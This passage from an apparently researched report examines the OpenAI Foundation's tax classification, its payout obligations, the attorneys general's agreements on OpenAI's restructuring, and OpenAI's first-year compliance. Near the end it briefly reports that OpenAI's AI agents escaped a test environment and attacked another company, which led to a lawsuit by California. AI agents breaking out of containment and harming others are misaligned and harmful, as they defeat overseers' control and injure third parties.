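If the IRS treated the shares as a gift from the company, they would count as about $130 billion from a single donor, and public support would fall to about 2% of the total. OpenAI could then ask the IRS to exclude them as an "unusual grant", an exception for large gifts that would distort the test. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Issues PLR Determining Unusual Grant Exclusion for Public Support* (June 2026) reported that the IRS had allowed another charity to exclude a substantial cash grant and so remain a public charity, but such a ruling protects only the charity that requested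 it.

Income from the shares threatens the Foundation's public charity status more than their value does. Dividends and interest count towards total support but not towards the public's share of it. On the 2020 to 2024 figures, the public's share would have fallen below one third with an extra $14.2 million of such income, which is less than 0.01% of the shares' $167 billion value. If the Foundation sold $1 billion of stock to pay for grants and held the proceeds at 4% interest, it would earn $14.2 million in about four months. A large cash gift from OpenAI Group would also lower the public's share, because most of it would be above the 2% limit.

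A charity whose public support falls below a third can still qualify with as little as 10% if the circumstances favour it. The IRS considers, among other things, whether the charity is set up to keep attracting public donations and whether its board represents a broad range of the public. The Foundation might find both hard to show, because it received only $4,433 in gifts in 2024 and most of its directors also run the company.

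The form also lets a charity qualify on the previous year's percentage, which delays any loss of status. OpenAI's 86.75% for 2024 therefore also covers 2025, the year it received the shares. The question is more open for 2026 and later than it was when Aprill and others began to debate it. The Foundation could protect its status by raising more money from the public or by holding little cash.

### What a 5% payout would require

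Five percent of the $167 billion that the Foundation reported for the end of 2025 is $8.35 billion. In March 2026 the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion, about 0.6% of the $167 billion. Beaty's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (2026) reported that it would spend this over the next year, while Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) gave the deadline as the end of 2026.

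The Foundation had already promised $25 billion in October 2025, without saying when it would spend the money. Spending it all would take 25 years at $1 billion a year, compared with three years at $8.35 billion a year.

The money is for life sciences and health, and for reducing the harm that AI may do to jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, became head of AI resilience, the Foundation's term for preparing society for the risks of more capable AI, including biological threats. Jacob Trefethen came from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving to run the health program. According to the news aggregator Mentat, the Foundation announced its first large commitment in May, $250 million for research into how to spread the economic gains from AI. In September it announced projects on public health data, forecasting for small farmers and voice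 technology.

Under the payout rule, a grant generally counts when the foundation pays it. The OpenAI Foundation had paid out only part of the $1 billion in grants it had approved by early December, so it could have counted less than that total. But a private foundation has until the end of the following year to meet its requirement, and reasonable administrative costs of its charitable work also count.

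Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups, makes the same comparison with a more recent valuation. In September it valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, so the 5% requirement would be about $10 billion. The campaign calls the slow pace surprising because Sam Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026. If so, the money could do the most good in the next few years.

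The $8.35 billion figure assumes that everything the Foundation owns counts in calculating the required payout. The rule covers assets held as investments, minus any debt used to buy them, and excludes those a foundation uses directly for its charitable work, such as an office or a laboratory. Shares normally count even when they are hard to sell, although a foundation may reduce their value by up to 10% if it can show that a sale would depress the price. The full 10% reduction would lower the requirement to about $7.5 billion. Leaving out the Foundation's rights to further shares would bring it to about $7 billion.

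OpenAI could argue for a much larger reduction. The code excludes businesses closely related to a foundation's charitable purpose and investments made mainly for charitable reasons. OpenAI says the company exists to carry out the charity's mission, so it could claim that the Foundation's controlling stake serves that mission. But OpenAI Group also exists to make money for its investors, which weakens the argument. Taylor also presented the Foundation's shares as a way to pay for philanthropy, which is the normal purpose of a foundation's investments.

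Without a public market for OpenAI's shares, the Foundation would have to find private buyers, and private companies usually restrict who may buy their stock. Selling a large block quickly could also lower the price of its remaining shares. The Foundation's rights to further shares are even harder to turn into cash because they depend on a valuation milestone.

But a year's payout is much smaller than the whole stake. The Foundation's figures imply that OpenAI Group was worth about $540 billion at the end of 2025, so the Foundation could have raised $8.35 billion by selling about 1.5% of the company. A stock market listing would make such sales easier, although securities rules limit how fast a controlling holder can sell. A private foundation can also meet the payout requirement by giving shares to other charities.

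### The case for stricter treatment

Critics argue that the Foundation has the features that worried Congress in 1969. Its wealth is almost all in one company, it controls that company, and nearly the same people run both. The Lilly Endowment, whose fortune comes largely from shares in the drug company Eli Lilly, is a private foundation and has to meet the payout requirement. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), names the Lilly Endowment as one of the two biggest private foundations.

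The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) collects several complaints of this kind. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the first $40.5 million round of grants "embarrassingly small" and objected that an organisation called a foundation has no duty to distribute its money. Catherine Bracy called the OpenAI Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation compared it with the charities that California created in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. Those charities kept the insurers' wealth for the public but had separate boards. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark also controls a very large company, but critics of the OpenAI Foundation say the Danish foundation's board is fully independent and makes large,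 predictable grants every year.

These critics mostly object to the outcome and do not claim that OpenAI has misread the tax code. The legal argument for reclassification is weak as long as the Foundation passes the support test, which does not depend on whether a charity's wealth is in one stock. The policy case is stronger because the test is meant to identify charities that depend on the public, yet the Foundation can pass it after receiving $7.7 million in gifts over five years, when its assets are now more than 20,000 times that amount.

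The critics might not like the result of reclassification. Many of them campaigned to keep the charity in control of OpenAI, and the limit on business holdings could force it to give up that control. ProMarket, an economics publication, wrote that the plan OpenAI dropped in May 2025 would have left the nonprofit as "a typical corporate foundation". The full set of private foundation rules could similarly leave the charity with more money for grants and less power over how the company develops AI. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders had chosen a public charity as the most effective way to pursue the mission.

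Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Beaty that people tend to focus on the money, but that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity is an equally important question. A payout rule would not address that question. Congress could require very large public charities to make payouts without limiting their control of a business. It has already applied one private foundation rule, the limit on business holdings, to some public charities that exist to support other charities.

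### Who can challenge the classification

The IRS can examine the Foundation's return, recalculate its public support and reclassify it. In *Determination Letter 1044023* (2010), for example, the IRS found that another charity had failed a related public support test. That charity kept its tax exemption but lost its status as a publicly supported organisation. Section 7428 of the code allows a charity that disagrees to ask a federal court to rule on its classification.

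Nobody else can use that section. Members of the public can complain to the IRS, but they cannot appeal if the agency does nothing. In 1976 the Supreme Court refused to let low-income patients sue over the IRS's tax treatment of hospitals that had turned them away, because they could not show that a different tax rule would have led the hospitals to treat them. Someone who wanted larger grants from the OpenAI Foundation would probably face the same difficulty.

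OpenAI's critics have taken a related complaint to a state attorney general instead. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI rejected a petition's claim that it had violated its tax-exempt status. That accusation is more serious than being misclassified as a public charity, since private foundations are tax-exempt too. An attorney general cannot change a charity's federal classification, but would have more rules to enforce if the IRS reclassified it as a private foundation. Delaware's corporation law by default requires private foundations to avoid the conduct that the federal taxes penalize, so the state could also act on a missed payout.

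The federal and state governments may both lack the resources to pursue a case this large. Aprill and Chan Loui warn in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that shrunken budgets will make effective intervention difficult. The IRS removes names from the rulings it publishes, so a decision about OpenAI might be hard to recognise. The clearest public sign of reclassification would be the Foundation filing a Form 990-PF instead of the usual Form 990, which might come more than a year after the change took effect.

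## The attorneys general's review of OpenAI's restructuring

Tax secrecy hides most of what the IRS does about a charity, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California published the terms on which they let OpenAI restructure. Each office investigated for more than a year. In October 2025 both agreed not to object, in return for about 20 commitments on how the charity would control the company and what OpenAI would disclose. Some of these commitments depend on contracts and resolutions that OpenAI has kept private, and people outside the two offices probably cannot enforce any of the commitments.

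### The legal basis

California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act makes the attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets and seeing that charities follow their articles of incorporation. OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation, but the act also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California. The act is the legal basis for the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI.

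Delaware has authority because the charity is incorporated there. Its law governs the duties of the charity's directors, and its attorney general represents the charity's beneficiaries. Under *Oberly v. Kirby*, when directors have a personal interest in a deal, the attorney general can in effect ratify it by not challenging it. A formal decision not to object was therefore very valuable to OpenAI.

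Neither attorney general could veto the restructuring. California requires the attorney general's consent before a nonprofit sells a hospital, but OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) pointed out that the statute covers only health facilities. The attorneys general would have had to ask a court to stop the deal. A lawsuit was still a serious threat, because OpenAI's recent investors had made their money conditional on a prompt change of structure.

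California's authority was also open to dispute. Courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations argued in a petition to Attorney General Rob Bonta that this rule did not apply to OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers declined to debate the question while relations with his office were cooperative. The memorandum only partly settles the question, because a California court would hear any dispute but Delaware law defines the directors' duties.

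### From the first letter to the two non-objections

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) quotes her letter, in which she asked to see the terms of any deal before it closed. Jennings wrote that OpenAI's beneficiaries had a stake in whether charitable assets passed into private hands "without due consideration".

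Bonta may have started earlier. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said his investigation had lasted a year and a half, which would put its start in spring 2024. By November 2024, OpenAI was in early talks with his office. In *OpenAI in Regulator Talks to Become For-Profit Company* (2024), Bloomberg Law expected regulators to examine how OpenAI valued its intellectual property, including ChatGPT.

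OpenAI published its restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. A new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the charity would hire staff for projects in fields such as health care, education and science. The charity would keep some shares but have no more say than any other minority stockholder. Delaware's attorney general soon disclosed an investigation into the move in a brief to the federal court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025).

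On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. In its letter to Bonta ten days after the announcement, OpenAI described the reversal as the board's own decision, made after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general's offices.

OpenAI may also have wanted to protect itself from a takeover. Musk bid $97.4 billion for the charity in February 2025. That month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the charity to fend off a hostile takeover, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes. Such rights protect the sitting directors against large investors, whether or not those directors care much about the mission.

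The attorneys general spent almost six months on the revised plan. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and delusions, they wrote to OpenAI together to raise "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. Their letter described safe deployment as "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission", according to *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* in Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. On that view, an unsafe product can breach charity law, which gave the two officials a reason to negotiate over safety as well as money.

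OpenAI gave California notice of the final deal on 10 and 13 October. The two sides finalized the memorandum on 27 October. Delaware issued its statement the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

### What the investigators could see

Jennings hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company. In May 2025, before she chose the bank, Bloomberg Law's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that she wanted an independent valuation of OpenAI's assets. The valuation mattered because one of her stated aims was a fair deal for the charity, both financially and in access to OpenAI's technology. She accepted the 26% share, but her announcement gave neither Moelis's figures nor its opinion on whether that share was fair.

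Bonta's office also worked from private material. The California memorandum quotes a board resolution that OpenAI has not released and the new company's charter, which OpenAI filed a day later. On price, Bonta relied on OpenAI's information and on the premise that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the charity. The memorandum mentions his advisers but does not name them or include a valuation. In 2026 a coalition of OpenAI's critics asked him to commission an independent valuation before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group.

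According to OpenAI, the charity's board also had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. In its account, OpenAI does not name the advisers or give their figures. All but one of the charity's directors at the time were also to serve on the company's board.

An analyst valuing what the charity was giving up would need to know the caps on investors' profits and how likely those profits were to exceed them. OpenAI has not published the details of the caps. The attorneys general could demand them, or sue if OpenAI refused.

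### The 26% stake and the warrant

Under the 2019 structure, the charity had a capped stake in the business as well as its claim on profits above the caps. It had received the stake in exchange for the assets it moved into the subsidiary. OpenAI says an independent valuation supported the price. Reuters put the stake at about 2% in 2023.

In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI might give the charity about $30 billion in shares for these interests. Not For Private Gain calculates that this was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on which of two valuations is used. The figure later rose to $100 billion, which Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the officials to reject. The final stake of 26% was worth about $130 billion, which implies a company valuation of $500 billion. Obsolete attributes the final sum to OpenAI's soaring valuation, but the charity's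 percentage also rose. At a $500 billion valuation, the share discussed in January would have been worth between $45 billion and $95 billion.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a set price. It pays off only if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If no new shares were issued, the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion in 2040. The further the share price is above the tenfold mark, the more shares the Foundation gets.

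OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or exactly what the Foundation would pay for them. If the Foundation had to pay ten times the 2025 price, the warrant would be worth nothing until OpenAI's valuation passed $5 trillion. If it could buy at the 2025 price, nine-tenths of each share's value would be profit at that valuation. A person involved in the talks told The Information that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a $5 trillion valuation, which suggests terms closer to the 2025 price. Without the terms, an outsider can't check the $26.8 billion value on the Foundation's 2025 tax return.

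Some critics think the charity gave up far too much. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the charity had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion, along with valuable control rights. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his view that a fair exchange would have left the charity with more than half the shares.

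Obsolete illustrates the loss with estimates of what artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be worth, made by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. On his assumptions, OpenAI's value could reach $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the charity most of the rest. Under the new structure, the charity's 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion and Microsoft's 27% slightly more. The charity would also get whatever its warrant yields.

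OpenAI replies that the charity now has something it can use. The Foundation can sell ordinary shares or borrow against them, whereas a claim on profits above the caps pays nothing until investors have received enormous returns. Sam Altman also argued in May 2025 that the caps suited a world with one dominant AGI developer rather than many. The exchange probably favours the charity if OpenAI becomes merely a very large company, but it looks much worse if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders had in mind, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

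The warrant may also affect the Foundation's judgement. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that rewarding the charity for tenfold growth within a fixed period gives it a reason to favour speed, including when its Safety and Security Committee decides whether to hold back a model.

### What OpenAI must publish

The California memorandum has 28 numbered paragraphs. Not For Private Gain (2026) matches nearly all of the memorandum's commitments to paragraphs in the Delaware statement. The exceptions concern California itself, such as the location of OpenAI's headquarters.

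Only two paragraphs create duties to publish. Under paragraph 4, OpenAI Group must publish the OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles. In the Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was a key concession. But the company has to publish the Charter and describe it as its principles, not follow each part of it. Not For Private Gain argues that the stop-and-assist commitment would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

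Paragraph 17 may prove more useful. It requires OpenAI Group to provide "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission", which is more than Delaware's PBC law requires. But it sets no topics or measures and does not require an outside check. A report on user numbers and scientific breakthroughs might satisfy it without disclosing whether the safety committee had ever disagreed with management.

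### What OpenAI must tell the attorney general

Bonta's office gets considerably more information than the public.

| Paragraph | What OpenAI must provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The contract giving the Safety and Security Committee its approval right, and any material amendments | Promptly |
| 11 | Notice of material changes to the committee's authority | In advance, with no set number of days |
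| 18 | Meetings with senior staff of OpenAI Group | Quarterly, or more often if needed |
| 18 | Meetings with members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee | Twice a year |
| 19 | Notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new company mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a headquarters move out of California | At least 21 days ahead |

The 21-day notice has the most detailed rules. Under paragraph 20, it must contain every material fact, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed, so the waiting period does not begin. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, but he cannot veto it. If he disliked a proposed sale of the company, he would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI to drop it or prepare a lawsuit.

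Paragraph 2 lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock, on which the Foundation's control depends. Paragraph 19 does not explicitly mention this step. Giving up the stock would probably count as a change of control and so require notice, but explicit wording would have been safer.

The memorandum also doesn't specifically require OpenAI to report safety incidents. Before the regular meetings, OpenAI must give the office "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission", which would presumably include a serious incident. Neither side has to publish the notices, the agendas or any record of what OpenAI disclosed.

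### How the charity must control the company

Paragraph 2 confirms the Foundation's "sole power" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but it doesn't describe the power to remove them as sole. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's charter also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though the other stockholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Removal this way is unlikely for now. If the Foundation voted its 26% against it, the motion would need about 90% of the remaining shares, which would be impossible without Microsoft's.

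Under paragraph 7, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, create most other kinds of stock that vote on directors, or change its charter in ways that particularly hurt the Class N holder. These requirements protect the Foundation's control better than its wealth. For example, the rule on voting stock lets the company issue Class B common stock for an acquisition without approval, which would shrink the Foundation's percentage stake.

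Paragraph 8 goes furthest beyond ordinary PBC law. On safety and security issues, it requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A director voting on whether to delay a risky model must therefore ignore the lost revenue. The usual balancing applies to all other issues. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for leaving out lobbying, where profit and mission may also conflict. The rule's scope depends largely on what counts as a "safety and security" issue, which the memorandum does not define beyond including everything the Safety and Security Committee does.

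Paragraphs 9 and 11 give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safety measures or halt a model's release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Paragraph 10 requires the committee's chair to sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. The chair may still observe all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as the company's directors. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, was the first chair under this arrangement.

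The terms on independence are less strict. Paragraph 14 required a second director to serve only on the charity's board within a year. OpenAI met this condition in September 2026, but two such directors cannot outvote the rest. Paragraph 15 requires most of the company's directors to be independent, meaning they are not managers or employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. But the company's board decides who meets this standard. Obsolete counted four of the company's eight directors in October 2025 whose independence could plausibly be disputed. They were Altman, who is an employee, and three others whose businesses were customers of OpenAI or stood to gain from its commercial success. By that count, the board was one short of an independent majority.

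Directors who sit on both boards must also attend yearly training on their separate duties, including how to put the charity's mission first. The company's chief compliance officer, an employee of the business, provides the training together with outside lawyers.

### Enforcement

If OpenAI Group never published its annual report, Bonta could go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which hears disputes under paragraph 24 of the memorandum. He would probably ask for an order requiring publication, and a judge could hold the company in contempt if it disobeyed. The memorandum sets no fine, appoints no monitor and has no timetable for correcting a breach. Damages would be hard to calculate because the public's loss from a missing report has no obvious dollar value.

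To enforce the memorandum, Bonta would have to bring a case against the Foundation, because OpenAI Group is not a party to it, although the company has to carry out many of the terms. The Foundation would then have to use its control over the company to make it comply. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI OpCo, one of the operating companies, signed the memorandum on the Foundation's behalf.

Most of the commitments appear under the heading "Representations", which in contracts usually means statements of fact, but a court would probably treat them as promises. The words "It is therefore agreed" come directly after the heading, and many of the paragraphs use "will" or "shall" about later years. OpenAI could still argue from the heading that it only had to describe the new structure accurately at the time.

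Bonta has a different remedy if OpenAI made a false statement. Under paragraphs 22 and 28, his decision not to object depends on OpenAI's statements to him being accurate and omitting no material facts, and on no material change having occurred that would have required an update. If OpenAI misled him, he could challenge the restructuring itself. But a court would hesitate to undo a deal after investors had put in billions of dollars, and a public share sale would make the deal even harder to undo. The condition also offers little protection against facts his office never discovers.

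Both attorneys general keep their ordinary powers over charities. If the safety committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could sue the Foundation's directors for breach of duty, even if OpenAI had followed every procedure. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that this partly makes up for the overlap between the boards. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

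California later turned to other laws. In September 2026 Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The regular meetings had evidently not given his office all the information it wanted. Two months later he sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists unfair competition and nuisance law in its caption, but not charity law. Unfair competition law provides for civil penalties, which the memorandum does not. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

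Outsiders have few ways to invoke the agreement. Under paragraph 23, its terms apply only to the parties. California courts sometimes let people enforce a contract that others made for their benefit, but would probably be reluctant to extend this right to everyone who might benefit from AI. A private person can also ask the attorney general for relator status, which is permission to sue in the state's name. Bonta's office refused Musk's application in April 2025. Under the *Holt* decision, a dissenting director might be able to sue over a breach of charitable duty, but the board approved the restructuring unanimously.

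The agreement has no end date, and neither side can withdraw alone. But a future attorney general could end it with OpenAI's written consent, and the text does not require a hearing or public notice.

### The documents that stayed private

Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had still not published several documents that give the commitments much of their meaning.

| Document | What outsiders can't check |
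|---|---|
| The charity's board resolution of 15 September 2024 | The full powers of the Safety and Security Committee |
| The contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group on the committee's approval right | Which decisions need approval, and what happens if the company goes ahead without it |
| The Support and Services Agreement | What staff, technology and other help the company gives the Foundation |
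| The warrant | How many shares the Foundation could buy, and at what price |

The first two documents matter most for safety. The memorandum quotes one sentence of the resolution and describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice", meaning the practice before the restructuring. Without knowing what that practice was, a reader can't tell whether the committee must approve every major model or can choose when to step in. It is also unclear how the approval right applies to models that OpenAI uses internally, since the memorandum's clearest example is halting a release.

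Under the support agreement, the company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. These terms are generous, but their value depends on how much the Foundation requests. A committee of part-time directors would need its own experts to question a company with thousands of employees, and the memorandum does not set a minimum number of experts.

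OpenAI must send California the approval contract, so Bonta's office should be able to tell whether the committee has real power. No similar clause requires it to send the support agreement or the warrant, though OpenAI may have shown them to investigators during the review. The company's charter is public, and Obsolete posted a copy on the day of the restructuring, so readers can confirm that the rule on safety decisions exists but not how the committee applies it.

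### The December 2024 plan and the outcome

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's final structure with the December 2024 plan and with the structure both were meant to replace. The table lists its main findings.

| Subject | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
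| The charity's control | Management of the whole business | A minority stockholder's votes | Choice of directors, and approval of safety decisions |
| Supervision by attorneys general | Yes, through the charity's control | Almost none over the business | Yes, over the charity's powers and the agreed commitments |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the charity | No special right | No special right |
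| The charity's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | A reported $30 billion in shares | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus the warrant |

The campaign, which had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring, called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal but still considered it contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. In the campaign's view, the attorneys general lost some of their reach because the charity no longer manages the business, but they gained specific terms to enforce and regular meetings at which to ask questions.

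The nonprofit's loss of control over AGI received less attention. Under the earlier arrangement with Microsoft, OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that decision would effectively end the partnership. An independent panel must now verify any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps some commercial rights to later products through 2032, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last until the panel confirms AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first, as Fortune (2025) reported. The charity can therefore no longer keep AGI off the market simply by declaring that it exists.

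### The defence and the critics

Jennings and Bonta defend the agreements by arguing that without their intervention, the charity might have become a grant-maker with no authority over OpenAI's models. Jennings said after "a long and intensive negotiation" that the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security". Bonta said his office had secured concessions to protect the charitable assets, put safety first and keep OpenAI in California.

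OpenAI's argument is mostly about money. In its letter to Bonta, it described rivals with far larger budgets, including Meta, which planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, and Google, which planned to spend $75 billion. Many potential investors had declined to join OpenAI's recent funding rounds because its shares did not work like ordinary stock. OpenAI's lawyers argued that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would decide how AGI developed. They compared OpenAI's structure to that of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and whose foundation controls a for-profit company. The comparison is loose because Mozilla's company has no outside stockholders expecting a return.

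Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that the old structure was much of an obstacle, arguing that capping returns at 100 times an investor's money does not seriously limit fundraising. The Japanese investor SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion as the restructuring went through, which gives OpenAI some support. The approval shows that investors wanted the change, but not that OpenAI would have failed to raise enough without it.

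Others object that the charity is still too close to the company. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted the assets moved to an independent charity. Its model was the health insurers of the 1990s, including Blue Cross of California, which gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the health cases involved conversions to for-profit status and relied on a special statute. The legal distinction is fair, but it doesn't address the coalition's complaint that the people supervising the company also run it.

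Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the charity's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the safety committee needed more independence. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee, but said its value would depend on who served on it and how closely they were tied to OpenAI. OpenAI did not answer CalMatters' questions about safeguards for the charity's independence.

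Obsolete makes a broader objection, citing legal experts who said OpenAI should have had to prove that the restructuring would advance its mission. Neither the memorandum nor Jennings's announcement contains a finding that it would do so better than the existing structure. The attorneys general may have considered that question in private, but they published only their reasons for not objecting. They also had reason to prefer a settlement. A lawsuit could have stopped the restructuring, but it would have taken years, and a loss could have left them without the concessions they had won.

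## OpenAI's first year under the agreements

A year after the restructuring, outsiders could confirm that OpenAI had kept about a quarter of the commitments it made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Many of the other commitments concern private meetings, contracts and board decisions, which only OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices can check. A security incident in July 2026 was the first serious public test of the charity's power over safety. Four months later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident.

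### Which commitments outsiders could check

The fullest assessment is an update that Not For Private Gain published in September 2026. Five advocates wrote it: Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode AI. Their campaign had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring, so they had a strong motive to look for breaches. They rated 20 commitments and did not call any definitely broken.

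| Rating | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; control through Class N stock; an unchanged mission; publication of the OpenAI Charter; the Safety and Security Committee's power to require safety measures |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Duties of the Foundation's directors; charitable assets held in California; the Foundation's approval of major changes; the committee's oversight role and approval contract; its chair's position and access; meetings with the attorneys general; 21-day notices; directors' training |
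| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Uncertain | 1 | Governance policies and three committees of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions; staff and resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only on the Foundation's board; the annual public report |

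"Presumed compliant" means that the authors saw no sign of a breach and little or no proof that OpenAI had done what it agreed to do. They found nothing public about how often OpenAI meets the attorneys general or what it tells them. They do not expect OpenAI ever to confirm publicly that directors have completed their annual training. The Safety and Security Committee's power over OpenAI's models depends heavily on a contract that gives it an approval right. OpenAI has not disclosed whether that contract is still in force, so the authors had to assume it is.

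The eight presumptions therefore reflect what outsiders can't see more than how well OpenAI has behaved. The same is largely true of the one "uncertain" rating, which covers the company's audit, compensation and nominating committees, because OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that they exist. Together these two ratings account for nine of the 20 commitments.

The "compliant" ratings mostly concern commitments that OpenAI could meet by changing nothing. Its headquarters are still in San Francisco, the Charter is still on its website and its mission is the same. The committee's power to require safety measures is an exception, because somebody has to exercise it. Evidence that the committee had done so came from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, where its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested delays to models. Without the lawsuit, this rating would probably also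 have had to rest on a presumption of compliance.

OpenAI's commitment to continue reducing risks to teenagers is hard to assess because the agreements set no level of safety that it must reach. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over measures that the state considers inadequate. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, but child safety experts doubted that it would be enough. With real evidence on both sides and no set standard, a rating can hardly be more precise than "partially compliant".

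The rating for control covers votes, not money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that this reduced the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 22.3%, if the company issued new shares for the full amount. The agreements allow this dilution, and the stake's value still rose to roughly $190 billion.

The Foundation could face a larger loss under OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity. OpenAI hasn't said whether its own contribution would come from new or existing shares. At the March valuation, 5% of OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion. If all of it came from the Foundation, the charity alone would bear the loss, giving up more than a fifth of its stake.

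### The annual mission report

OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward its mission at least once a year. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the first report was due around 28 October 2026. Searches on 6 December 2026 found no such report.

OpenAI may have published a report under an unexpected title, though one that readers can't find would hardly meet the agreement's call for "fully public reports". OpenAI could also argue that it isn't late yet, because the words "at least annually" set no date for the first report and a company needs some time after a year ends to write about it. That might excuse a delay of a few months, but not one that lasts well into 2027. Anthropic, which has no such agreement with an attorney general, published its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) with a closing commentary from its trust.

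In September, Not For Private Gain had listed eight topics that OpenAI's report should cover. The table shows what the public knew about each one at the time.

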